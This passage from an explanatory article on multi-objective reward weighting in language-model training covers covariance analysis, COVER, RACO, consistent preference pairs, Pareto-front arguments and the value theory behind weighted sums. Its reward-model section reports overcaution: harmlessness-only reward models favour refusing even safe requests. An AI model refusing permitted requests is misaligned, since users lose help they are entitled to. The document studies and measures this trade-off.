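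To check that the decline came from combining the rewards, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Rewards used | Accuracy | Clarity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Brevity only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
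| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone also made most answers clear and halved their length. Adding the other two rewards brought clarity close to its maximum and shortened the answers much further, but reduced accuracy by a third.

Larger models showed the same contrast. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B still wrote about 650 tokens per answer at the end of training, while the other large models' answers had shrunk to about 100. In the one small Qwen3 run where accuracy fell, answers had shrunk to about 210 tokens. A likely cause of the drops in accuracy is that the answers became too short to include the working.

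### What the rule does not explain

The covariance rule did not predict the loss of accuracy on MATH-500. The covariance between accuracy and the weighted sum was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts, so the rule predicted that accuracy would keep rising.

The design of the rewards makes a negative value unlikely. With yes-or-no rewards and equal weights of 1, the covariance of accuracy with the sum is

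p(1 − p) × (1 + b + c)

where p is the share of correct answers, b is the share of correct answers that are short minus the share of wrong answers that are short, and c is the same difference for clarity. Even if every correct answer were long and every wrong one short, b would be −1, and the covariance could be negative only if correct answers were also less clear. That should be rare, since an answer needs a box to count as either correct or clear.

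If the covariance is positive at every step, the rule predicts a rise at every step, so the mismatch must come from something the rule leaves out, not from its covering only one step at a time, as Lu and Jiang suggest. The rule treats the probability of each answer as separately adjustable, but in a real network, learning to answer one problem briefly can shorten the answers to all the others, including problems that need more working.

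They also suggest why the models differ. Training can stall at a poor compromise if the model gives the best answer very little probability, if that answer has a low combined score, or if the updates for its individual tokens cancel out. Some of these quantities take too much compute to calculate for modern models, so it is unclear whether they differ between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

The rule did better on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. One reward there, a proxy for helpfulness, increased with response length up to 150 words, while another favored brevity. The helpfulness reward covaried negatively with the weighted sum on 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04, though results varied between runs by nearly as much.

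### COVER: raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang turned the rule into a training method called COVER. It keeps a running average of the covariance between each reward and how strongly training reinforces each answer. When this average is below a target, COVER raises the reward's weight:

ln(new weight) = ln(old weight) + learning rate × shortfall

It never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total. The table shows the effect of different accuracy targets on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

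| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Brevity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but somewhat reduced brevity. The running average normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so the model could never reach a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. With a target of 0.15, where the timing of COVER's adjustments could depend on the covariance, accuracy did not improve. The gain therefore seems to come from steadily shifting weight towards accuracy, and a larger fixed weight might have achieved much of it. Lu and Jiang tried other fixed weights only on IFEval. There, fixing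 the weights at COVER's averages gave an instruction-following score of 0.676, compared with 0.714 for COVER and 0.693 for equal weights.

COVER also did not help against a sudden collapse. When training shortened the news summaries from 44 tokens to about 4, their coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER.

Equal fixed weights did about as well as COVER on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, where the three qualities improved together. Accuracy ended at 0.848 with fixed weights and 0.830 with COVER, and clarity was perfect with both. The rule explains why. If the covariance between r₁ and r₂ in the earlier example were 0.5 instead of −0.5, the covariance of r₁ with the sum would be 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and no positive weights could make it negative. Changing the weights would affect only how fast each reward rose, and that difference disappears as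 the rewards approach their maximum.

COVER still raised the accuracy weight on 77% of the GSM8K steps. When nearly every answer is correct, accuracy hardly varies, so its covariance is small even though nothing is wrong. A developer can't tell from a low covariance whether a reward is declining or has levelled off.

### Moving the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, had earlier proposed two ways to change the rewards during training. One keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the Pareto front found so far. This factor changes the strength of the training signal without changing the trade-off between rewards. Under the usual GRPO formula it should have no effect, because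 dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The small differences in the GRPO results, such as 0.850 against 0.832 for accuracy, may therefore be due to chance.

The other method does change the balance, by multiplying each weight at every step by an exponential factor that depends on how well that reward's gradient aligns with the sum of all the gradients, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. A reward gains weight if the model can still improve a lot on it and if that improvement also helps the other rewards. In a test on Qwen3-8B with the same three qualities, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

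With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 0.836, while shortening answers from 831 tokens to 650 and raising clarity from 0.948 to 0.980. With REINFORCE, it improved accuracy, length and clarity. These figures are averages over each method's best checkpoints.

But Qwen3-8B is also the large model on which the three qualities improved together in Lu and Jiang's tests. The gradient-based method seems to help least where the objectives conflict most. On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, shortening the answers lowered accuracy, and Lu and colleagues report only limited gains. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it ended with an accuracy of 0.361, practically the same as with equal fixed weights.

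### Correcting the direction of each step

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's weights and changes the direction of the training step. Its method, RACO, trains directly on comparisons, as DPO does, with a separate loss for each objective.

Suppose a network has only two parameters. Quality improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and brevity in the direction (−0.5, 1), and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sum of the directions is (0.7, 0.2). Multiplying matching components and adding them gives the effect of a step in this direction on each objective:

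- quality: 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.7
- brevity: −0.5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.15

Brevity gets worse despite its positive weight. RACO adds a correction that favours the objective the original step serves worst, and limits the correction's length to a set fraction of that step's length. With a fraction of 0.4, the new direction is about (0.57, 0.46), which improves quality by 0.57 and brevity by about 0.18. When the correction mixes several gradients, RACO also caps each gradient's share at the user's weight for that objective, so that an objective with a small weight can't dominate the correction.

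Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO training converges, it converges to a point where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. Training directly on that loss could stop at the same point, so any advantage of RACO must come from the path it takes or how far it gets in a limited time.

A summarisation test with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B used two objectives, quality and brevity. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs, so the objectives conflicted on those pairs. Each objective's score measured how strongly the trained model favoured the summary that was better on that objective. With unequal weights, ordinary weighting usually improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. When the objectives favour opposite summaries, their scores for that pair add up to 1, so one can rise only as much as the other falls. For both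 averages to rise, the model must have learned more from the pairs on which the objectives agreed.

In a safety evaluation, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two other methods on four models, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, but at a weight of 0.2 it lost more often than it won in some cases. At high harmlessness weights, its responses were slightly less harmless than those of the other methods but much more helpful.

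RACO can't fix every case of interference, because interference can occur without opposed gradients. Lu and Jiang measured the gradients of their rewards and found hardly any conflict.

### Training only where the rewards agree

A more direct approach removes the disagreements from the training data. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair of responses consistent if the chosen one scores higher than the rejected one on every reward. By this standard, 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 are inconsistent on helpfulness and harmlessness.

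A Llama 3 model was first trained to be harmless and then trained for helpfulness on different sets of pairs. The table shows how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests, and how often GPT-4o judged it more helpful than the version with neither kind of training.

| Pairs used for helpfulness | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All the original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
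| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Keeping only the consistent pairs protected harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness, possibly because fewer pairs remained. Xu and colleagues therefore had the untrained model write eight more responses to each prompt. They then picked the consistent pair with the largest difference in helpfulness for each prompt. The new pairs kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness and most of the harmlessness.

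This works because, by the covariance formula for two answers, the rewards have a positive covariance when one answer is better on both, so raising one raises the other. But the method leaves hard trade-offs unresolved. It would discard the pair of responses A and B, since each is better on one quality, and the model would learn nothing from that pair about which to prefer. Xu and colleagues found that adding back a few slightly inconsistent pairs, about 5% to 10%, could improve helpfulness further with little loss of harmlessness. Above 20%, harmlessness could fall below that of competing methods.

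### Can fixed weights reach every good trade-off?

Lu and colleagues justify changing the weights by arguing that a fixed weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". This common claim is true when a system must always make the same choice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three options that have rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None is better than another on both rewards, so all three are on the Pareto front. But no weights select (1, 1), because if the weights add up to 1, its total is always 1, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5.

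A language model can vary its responses, and this changes the result. A policy that picks each of the first two options half the time averages (1.5, 1.5), which beats (1, 1) on both rewards. The general argument takes three steps:

1. Mixing two policies gives every average between theirs. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
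2. For any point on the Pareto front, the points that are better on every reward form another convex set, and nothing in it is achievable.
3. A straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two rewards, can always separate two such sets. Its slope gives weights under which no achievable point has a higher total than the chosen one.

So every point on the front has suitable fixed weights, although some of those weights may be zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for policies that can choose at random. The 2014 survey and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), which Lu and colleagues cite for their claim, also say that weighted sums are enough once random choice is allowed. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves the result for language models, assuming that the network can represent every distribution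 over responses and that training finds the best one.

A weaker version of the claim may still hold, because those assumptions can fail in practice. A real network can't represent every distribution, and training may stop before it reaches the best one it can represent. Lu and colleagues are right that the relationship between a network's parameters and its rewards is far from convex. But that is a training problem, and changing the reward weights isn't guaranteed to solve it. The weights may also allow more than one optimal point, as in the Safe RLHF example without a KL penalty, where every mixture of responses A and B tied.

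The argument also applies only to averages. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with two objectives, a mixture of at most two fixed policies can produce any point on the Pareto front. A balanced average may therefore come from mixing safe but useless answers with useful but harmful ones, as with the two models compared under rewarded soups. According to the 2014 survey, choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be unethical, however good the average result.

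*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. Someone who cares about each response may prefer a model that always scores (1, 1) to one that alternates between (3, 0) and (0, 3). For that person the common claim is right, because no fixed weights lead to (1, 1). Rewarding each response by the lower of its two scores can lead there, since (1, 1) then earns 1 and the other two options earn 0.

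## What the designs assume about values

Adjusting the weights can reduce interference between rewards, but it can't fix a combined score that ranks responses wrongly to begin with. A weighted sum ranks them correctly only if it is reasonable to assume that the things people value are independent of one another and trade off at a constant rate. The table shows which of the main designs make these assumptions.

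| Design | What is combined | Where the weights act | Constant trade-off rate? | Can rewards interact? | Who sets the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, in training | Normalised preference and rule scores | On the rewards | At any one moment | No | Developer |
| Llama 2-Chat | Safety and helpfulness scores, one at a time | No weights, only a threshold and tags | No | Yes | Developer |
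| Fine-Grained RLHF | Relevance, accuracy and completeness scores | On the rewards | Yes | No | Developer, by trial |
| HelpSteer2 | Predicted ratings | On the ratings | Yes | No | A search on a benchmark |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness reward and harm cost | On the cost | At any one step | No | Training, within the developer's limit |
| Reshaped rewards | Scores passed through curves | In the shape of each curve | No | No | Developer |
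| Rewarded soups | Network parameters | On the parameters, after training | Not set by the coefficients | Not by design | Developer or user |
| Combined decoding | Next-token probabilities | On the policies, during use | Yes, in the ideal case | No | User |
| GDPO | Rewards normalised for each question | On the normalised rewards | Within one question | No | Developer |
| Conditioned length reward | Correctness and brevity | On the rewards | No | Yes | Developer |

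Several designs let the exchange rate between rewards vary, at least across prompts or training steps. Only Llama 2-Chat's switch and the conditioned length reward deliberately let the level of one reward change how much another counts. The assumption that rewards contribute independently is therefore more common than the assumption of a constant rate, and it is harder to defend.

### A test with four responses

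Suppose someone asks how to make a toxic gas at home. Responses can differ in how useful they are to that person and in whether they are harmful.

| | Of little use | Very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A bare refusal | A refusal that explains which cleaning products never to mix |
| Harmful | A garbled recipe | A complete, working recipe |

Any sum has the form f(usefulness) + g(harm). Harm is the same within each row, so g cancels, and moving from left to right changes the sum by f(high) − f(low) in both rows. But most people would rank the informative refusal above the bare one, and the garbled recipe above the working one. To match those rankings, f(high) − f(low) would have to be positive in the harmless row and negative in the harmful row, which is impossible for any choice of weights. Reshaping the scores doesn't help, because f and g can already be any curves.

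A developer who fits a sum anyway gets a compromise that depends on the mix of harmless and harmful training examples. Suppose usefulness raises the true value from 1 to 3 in the harmless row and lowers it from −5 to −10 in the harmful row. If 90% of the examples are harmless, and useful responses are equally common in both rows, the best-fitting sum adds 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 for usefulness, so it wrongly ranks the working recipe above the garbled one. If half the examples are harmful, the figure is −1.5, and the sum wrongly ranks the bare refusal above the informative one.

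A heavy penalty on harm makes the problem harder to see but does not remove it. It ranks both recipes below both refusals, but with a credit of 1.3 and β at 1, training still multiplies the odds of the working recipe against the garbled one by about 3.7. A user who gets past the refusals is therefore more likely than before training to receive instructions that work.

### When a sum does represent preferences

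In economics, Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved the central theorem on when values can be added. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains it with the example of choosing a flat by size, location and rent. Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of two flats that agree on some attributes never depends on what those shared attributes are. Someone who prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, but reverses the choice when both cost £400, violates this condition. If preferences are complete and transitive and at least three attributes matter, a sum can represent them if and only if they are strongly separable, apart from a technical condition for continuous attributes. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook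 on decision analysis for the same result, with the condition named mutual preferential independence.

The recipe example fails this test, and milder preferences can fail it too. A developer might always want more accuracy, detail and brevity, other things being equal, yet prefer a long, detailed answer to a short one only when both are accurate.

With just two attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a sum needs a further condition called double cancellation. Write (a₁, b₁) for a response with helpfulness a₁ and harmlessness b₁. Suppose a judge finds (a₁, b₁) at least as good as (a₂, b₂), and (a₂, b₃) at least as good as (a₃, b₁). If a sum represents the judge's preferences, adding the two inequalities and cancelling a₂ and b₁ shows that (a₁, b₃) must be at least as good as (a₃, b₂). A judge who disagrees can't be represented by any sum. (The textbook prints a₂ for a₁ in the conclusion,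 apparently by mistake.)

None of this requires a constant trade-off rate. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, someone prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. In a linear sum, the first preference requires a larger weight on trousers and the second a larger weight on jackets, so no weights fit both. A sum can fit both if each quantity first passes through a nonlinear function. If three pairs of trousers are worth 2, six pairs 3, and three jackets 1.5, the totals are 2 against 1.5 and 3.5 against 3. The reshaped rewards of Maura-Rivero and colleagues are also additive but not linear. No fixed weights on the original rewards can select the balanced option (1, 1) over both (3, 0) and (0, 3), but adding the rewards' square roots would, since 1 + 1 is more than the square root of 3.

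However, Debreu's theorem is only about rankings, while training with a KL penalty also uses the size of the differences between scores. Smith and Dyer show how easily an analyst can confuse the two. They imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a measure of consumption. These preferences are separable, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But an analyst who asks about each attribute on its own and then adds the answers gets the rankings wrong. Suppose quality runs from 0.2 to 1, length runs from 0 to 50 years, and both have equal weight. With consumption held constant, zero years at perfect quality then scores the same as 50 years at the lowest quality.

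Separately trained reward models carry a similar risk. Comparisons of helpfulness alone don't show how much harmlessness people would give up for more helpfulness, so the training does not ensure that the two scores can be meaningfully added.

A policy also gives different responses with different probabilities, so choosing between policies is like choosing between lotteries. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls an attribute utility independent if preferences among lotteries over it don't depend on the levels of the others. If this holds for both of two attributes, the value of an outcome is

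u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the separate values, measured from the worst level, and k is a constant. A plain sum requires k to be zero. The two models compared under rewarded soups show what this means. The model whose responses are good on both counts or on neither has an average value of (u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂)/2, while the one whose responses are each good on a single count averages (u₁ + u₂)/2. Anyone who isn't indifferent between these models has a k other than zero.

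Even this formula doesn't work for the recipes, because utility independence lets the value of extra usefulness grow or shrink as harm increases, but not change from a benefit to a loss.

### Would better-defined rewards remove the interaction?

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends the use of sums. If someone wants a thing for its own sake, more of it should be an improvement when everything else that matters stays the same. Preferences that aren't separable may therefore only show that the list of attributes is wrong.

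The reply works for the toxic gas example. If a developer instead scores usefulness for legitimate purposes and expected damage, both recipes score zero for usefulness, because poisoning people is not a legitimate purpose, and the working recipe gets a larger penalty for damage. Adding the new scores ranks all four responses correctly. OpenAI's safe-completion reward goes partway toward this by penalising unsafe content according to its severity.

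But redefining an attribute moves the interaction into the reward model. To score legitimate usefulness, the model has to account for what a response could be used for, which is most of the harm judgement that the developer wanted to keep separate. The conditioned length reward does much the same thing openly, in effect replacing brevity with "brevity in a correct answer". If attributes keep being redefined this way, eventually only overall quality is left, and a sum fits perfectly only because it has one term.

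The reply is still useful as advice. A developer who finds an interaction should first ask whether the reward measures something people actually want. Asking this also helps with double counting. The textbook's flat hunter gives separate points for a good location, a short commute and getting up later. These overlap, and counting them separately reverses the choice between two flats. Mistakes count twice in HelpSteer2 for much the same reason.

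### Evidence from inside reward models

If reward models have to handle the interactions, it matters how well one network can learn several standards at once. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022. They trained three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and both together, using three random seeds for each combination. The table shows the models' average accuracy on four of the harmlessness tests.

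| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Refusing unsafe requests in XSTest | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answering safe requests in XSTest | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both objectives causes substantial interference. Their main measure, retention, is the share of cases the mixed model judges correctly out of those that at least one single-objective model judges correctly. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. These figures make the interference look worse than it is, because the single-objective models often gave opposite answers. In many of those cases one of them was right, but the mixed model could not agree with both. Random guessing would retain half of the two-option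 cases on average.

The results are more mixed when measured by plain accuracy. Across all 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged about 50% and the helpfulness-only models about 51%, so adding harmlessness data barely reduced accuracy. Across the eight harmlessness tests, the mixed models averaged about 61%, compared with 71% for the harmlessness-only models. But the harmlessness-only models favored refusals almost everywhere, including on safe requests. The mixed models' collapse on dangerous requests is a real loss, but part of the remaining drop comes from correcting that overcaution.

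The researchers also looked for the neurons responsible for helpfulness and harmlessness by selecting those most active on each kind of data. About half of all the neurons selected were common to both objectives, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group was probably about twice as large as either single-objective group, but that alone wouldn't explain such a big difference.

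Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons serve the same function for both objectives by copying the neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if the two sets of copied activity moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, but only −0.04 on helpfulness tests, compared with 0.09. The evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons therefore comes mainly from the eight harmlessness tests.

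These experiments support training separate reward models, as Meta did. They don't show that helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict, because a small network may use the same neurons for both only for lack of capacity. In Anthropic's tests, giving harmlessness more weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness much less in the largest model than in the smallest.

In *RMB*, a benchmark of larger models by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), models that judged helpfulness more accurately generally judged harmlessness more accurately too. The benchmark tested 19 reward models and judge models on more than 18,000 pairs of responses from 49 kinds of situation, and the accuracy scores on pairs had a correlation of about 0.7 across all 19. Among the top ten, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, which the researchers describe as a trade-off. But they chose the top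 ten by overall score, and a model that is weak on one quality can only make that list by being strong on the other, so the selection itself pushes the correlation down.

Some high-ranking models were specialists. Of the models that output a score, Starling-RM-34B was the best at judging harmlessness but only moderate on helpfulness, and the reverse was true of Eurus-RM-7B. A developer could sensibly use both, and would then have to combine their scores.

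### The case for fixed weights

A defender of fixed weights can accept all of this and reply that the weights were never meant as a theory of value. Wu and colleagues and NVIDIA both chose their weights based on results. On this view, a weight is a setting like the learning rate, and it is good if the trained model behaves well. Nobody has to believe that a false sentence is exactly 1.7 times as bad as a digression.

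This defence depends on how good the tests are. Weights tuned on ordinary prompts can fail on unusual ones, where the qualities combine differently, and an average score may not reveal the failure. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, give the example of a security expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. The right response depends on whether the expert has permission to test the system, so the model should ask. Bao and colleagues gave four current models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. The models recognised the difficulty and handled it properly in only 13.7% of their responses. The study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that weighted sums caused the failures, but it does show that models can behave well on average and still mishandle most prompts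 of this kind.

Mathematics provides a better defence. Any smooth valuation V of two scores is nearly linear close to a given point:

change in V ≈ (slope for r₁) × (change in r₁) + (slope for r₂) × (change in r₂)

A developer who only wants to improve the current policy slightly can use a weighted sum even if the true valuation has curves and interactions. The weights are the slopes of that valuation at the current policy. The KL penalty helps by discouraging large changes. Decision analysts have long taken a similar view of simple formulas, and Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, discusses using them as approximations when their assumptions fail.

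Suppose the true value of a policy is its average helpfulness multiplied by its average safety, and the current averages are 0.8 and 0.5. The slope of the true value is then 0.5 with respect to helpfulness and 0.8 with respect to safety.

| Change in helpfulness | Change in safety | Change in the weighted sum | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.002 | +0.0018 |
| +0.2 | −0.12 | +0.004 | −0.02 |

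The sum is almost exact for the small change, but for the large one it indicates a slight improvement when the policy has become clearly worse. A developer can reduce the error by training in short rounds and remeasuring the slopes each round, but then the weights are no longer fixed.

The approximation is also limited to a policy's averages and doesn't apply to single responses. Training compares responses as different as a refusal and a full recipe for the same prompt, even when the policy has barely moved. So if people care about how qualities combine within each response, a small KL divergence doesn't make their valuation linear.

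Weights are also easier to inspect than the preferences inside a single overall reward model, but a reader needs to know both the nominal and effective weights.

None of these defences works for hard limits. A valuation that jumps at a limit has no slope there, and tests that rarely reach the limit provide little evidence about where to set the weight. Inspecting the weight only confirms that violations are being traded off against other values. A hard limit is closer to what the philosopher James Griffin calls "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. If helpfulness scores have no upper bound, no finite weight can produce trumping. If they lie between 0 and 1 and a violation either occurs or doesn't, a penalty above 1 ranks every violation below every compliant response, although training still leaves violations some probability.

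### Does a weight need a common scale of value?

A developer who gives harmlessness twice the weight of helpfulness may seem to assume that both can be measured in the same units. Many philosophers deny that values can always be measured this way. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that the word "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

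The usual argument for such cases comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. A weighted sum can't represent this judgement. With equal weights, responses A and B from the worked example tie at 1, and raising A's helpfulness from 4 to 4.1 puts it ahead. Someone who couldn't choose between a frank, risky answer and a cautious one would probably still be unable to choose after so small an improvement.

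Pluralists, who believe there are several basic values, often take such cases at face value. Boot (2017) follows Hart in doubting that any scale can measure how much different goods contribute to the common good. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, David Wiggins calls two values incommensurable if "there is no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations where they matter. A fixed weight is a general way of trading off. Someone who agrees with Wiggins could still choose between two particular responses, but would have no reason to expect the same weight to suit every prompt.

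Monists believe there is only one basic value, such as welfare. They can treat helpfulness and harmlessness as two influences on it, and the weights as estimates of how strong each influence is. That gives the common scale a meaning, but it doesn't justify assuming that the two trade off at a constant rate or that they affect welfare independently. A working recipe for a toxic gas lowers welfare because it is useful, so monists have as much reason as pluralists to reject a sum in that case.

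John Broome and Ruth Chang take positions in between. Broome argues that the apparent gaps are only vagueness in words like "better", so it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang holds that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, whose creativity can be compared, but who worked in such different fields that calling them equally creative would be a mistake.

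A developer can choose a weight without settling this debate. Under a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximisation, a choice is justified if no alternative is better. If several balances between helpfulness and harmlessness meet that standard, the developer may pick any of them, and the weight represents the developer's choice of policy.

Even a pluralist has a reason to keep the weights fixed. With any fixed positive weights, a series of changes that never lowers the weighted total can't end with a model that is worse on every score. Without fixed weights, a developer might replace a model that scores (4, −3) on helpfulness and harmlessness with one that scores (0.9, −0.1), and then replace that with one that scores (3.8, −3.2). Each step may look acceptable because neither model seems better than the other, but the last model is worse than the first on both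 scores. Equal weights would have ruled out both steps, since the total falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.6.

A developer who announces that a new model is better because its weighted total went up is committed to the view that the qualities being scored can be compared on a common scale. If the model gained on one quality and lost on another, the developer needs to argue that the weights trade them off at the right rate, and having chosen the weights doesn't show that they do.

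Some pluralists would also object to weighing certain things against others at all. Raz argues that a person who would weigh a spouse's company against money isn't capable of that kind of companionship. A developer could take a similar view of betraying a user's confidence, and would then have a reason to forbid the betrayal outright, even if a very large penalty would produce almost the same behaviour.
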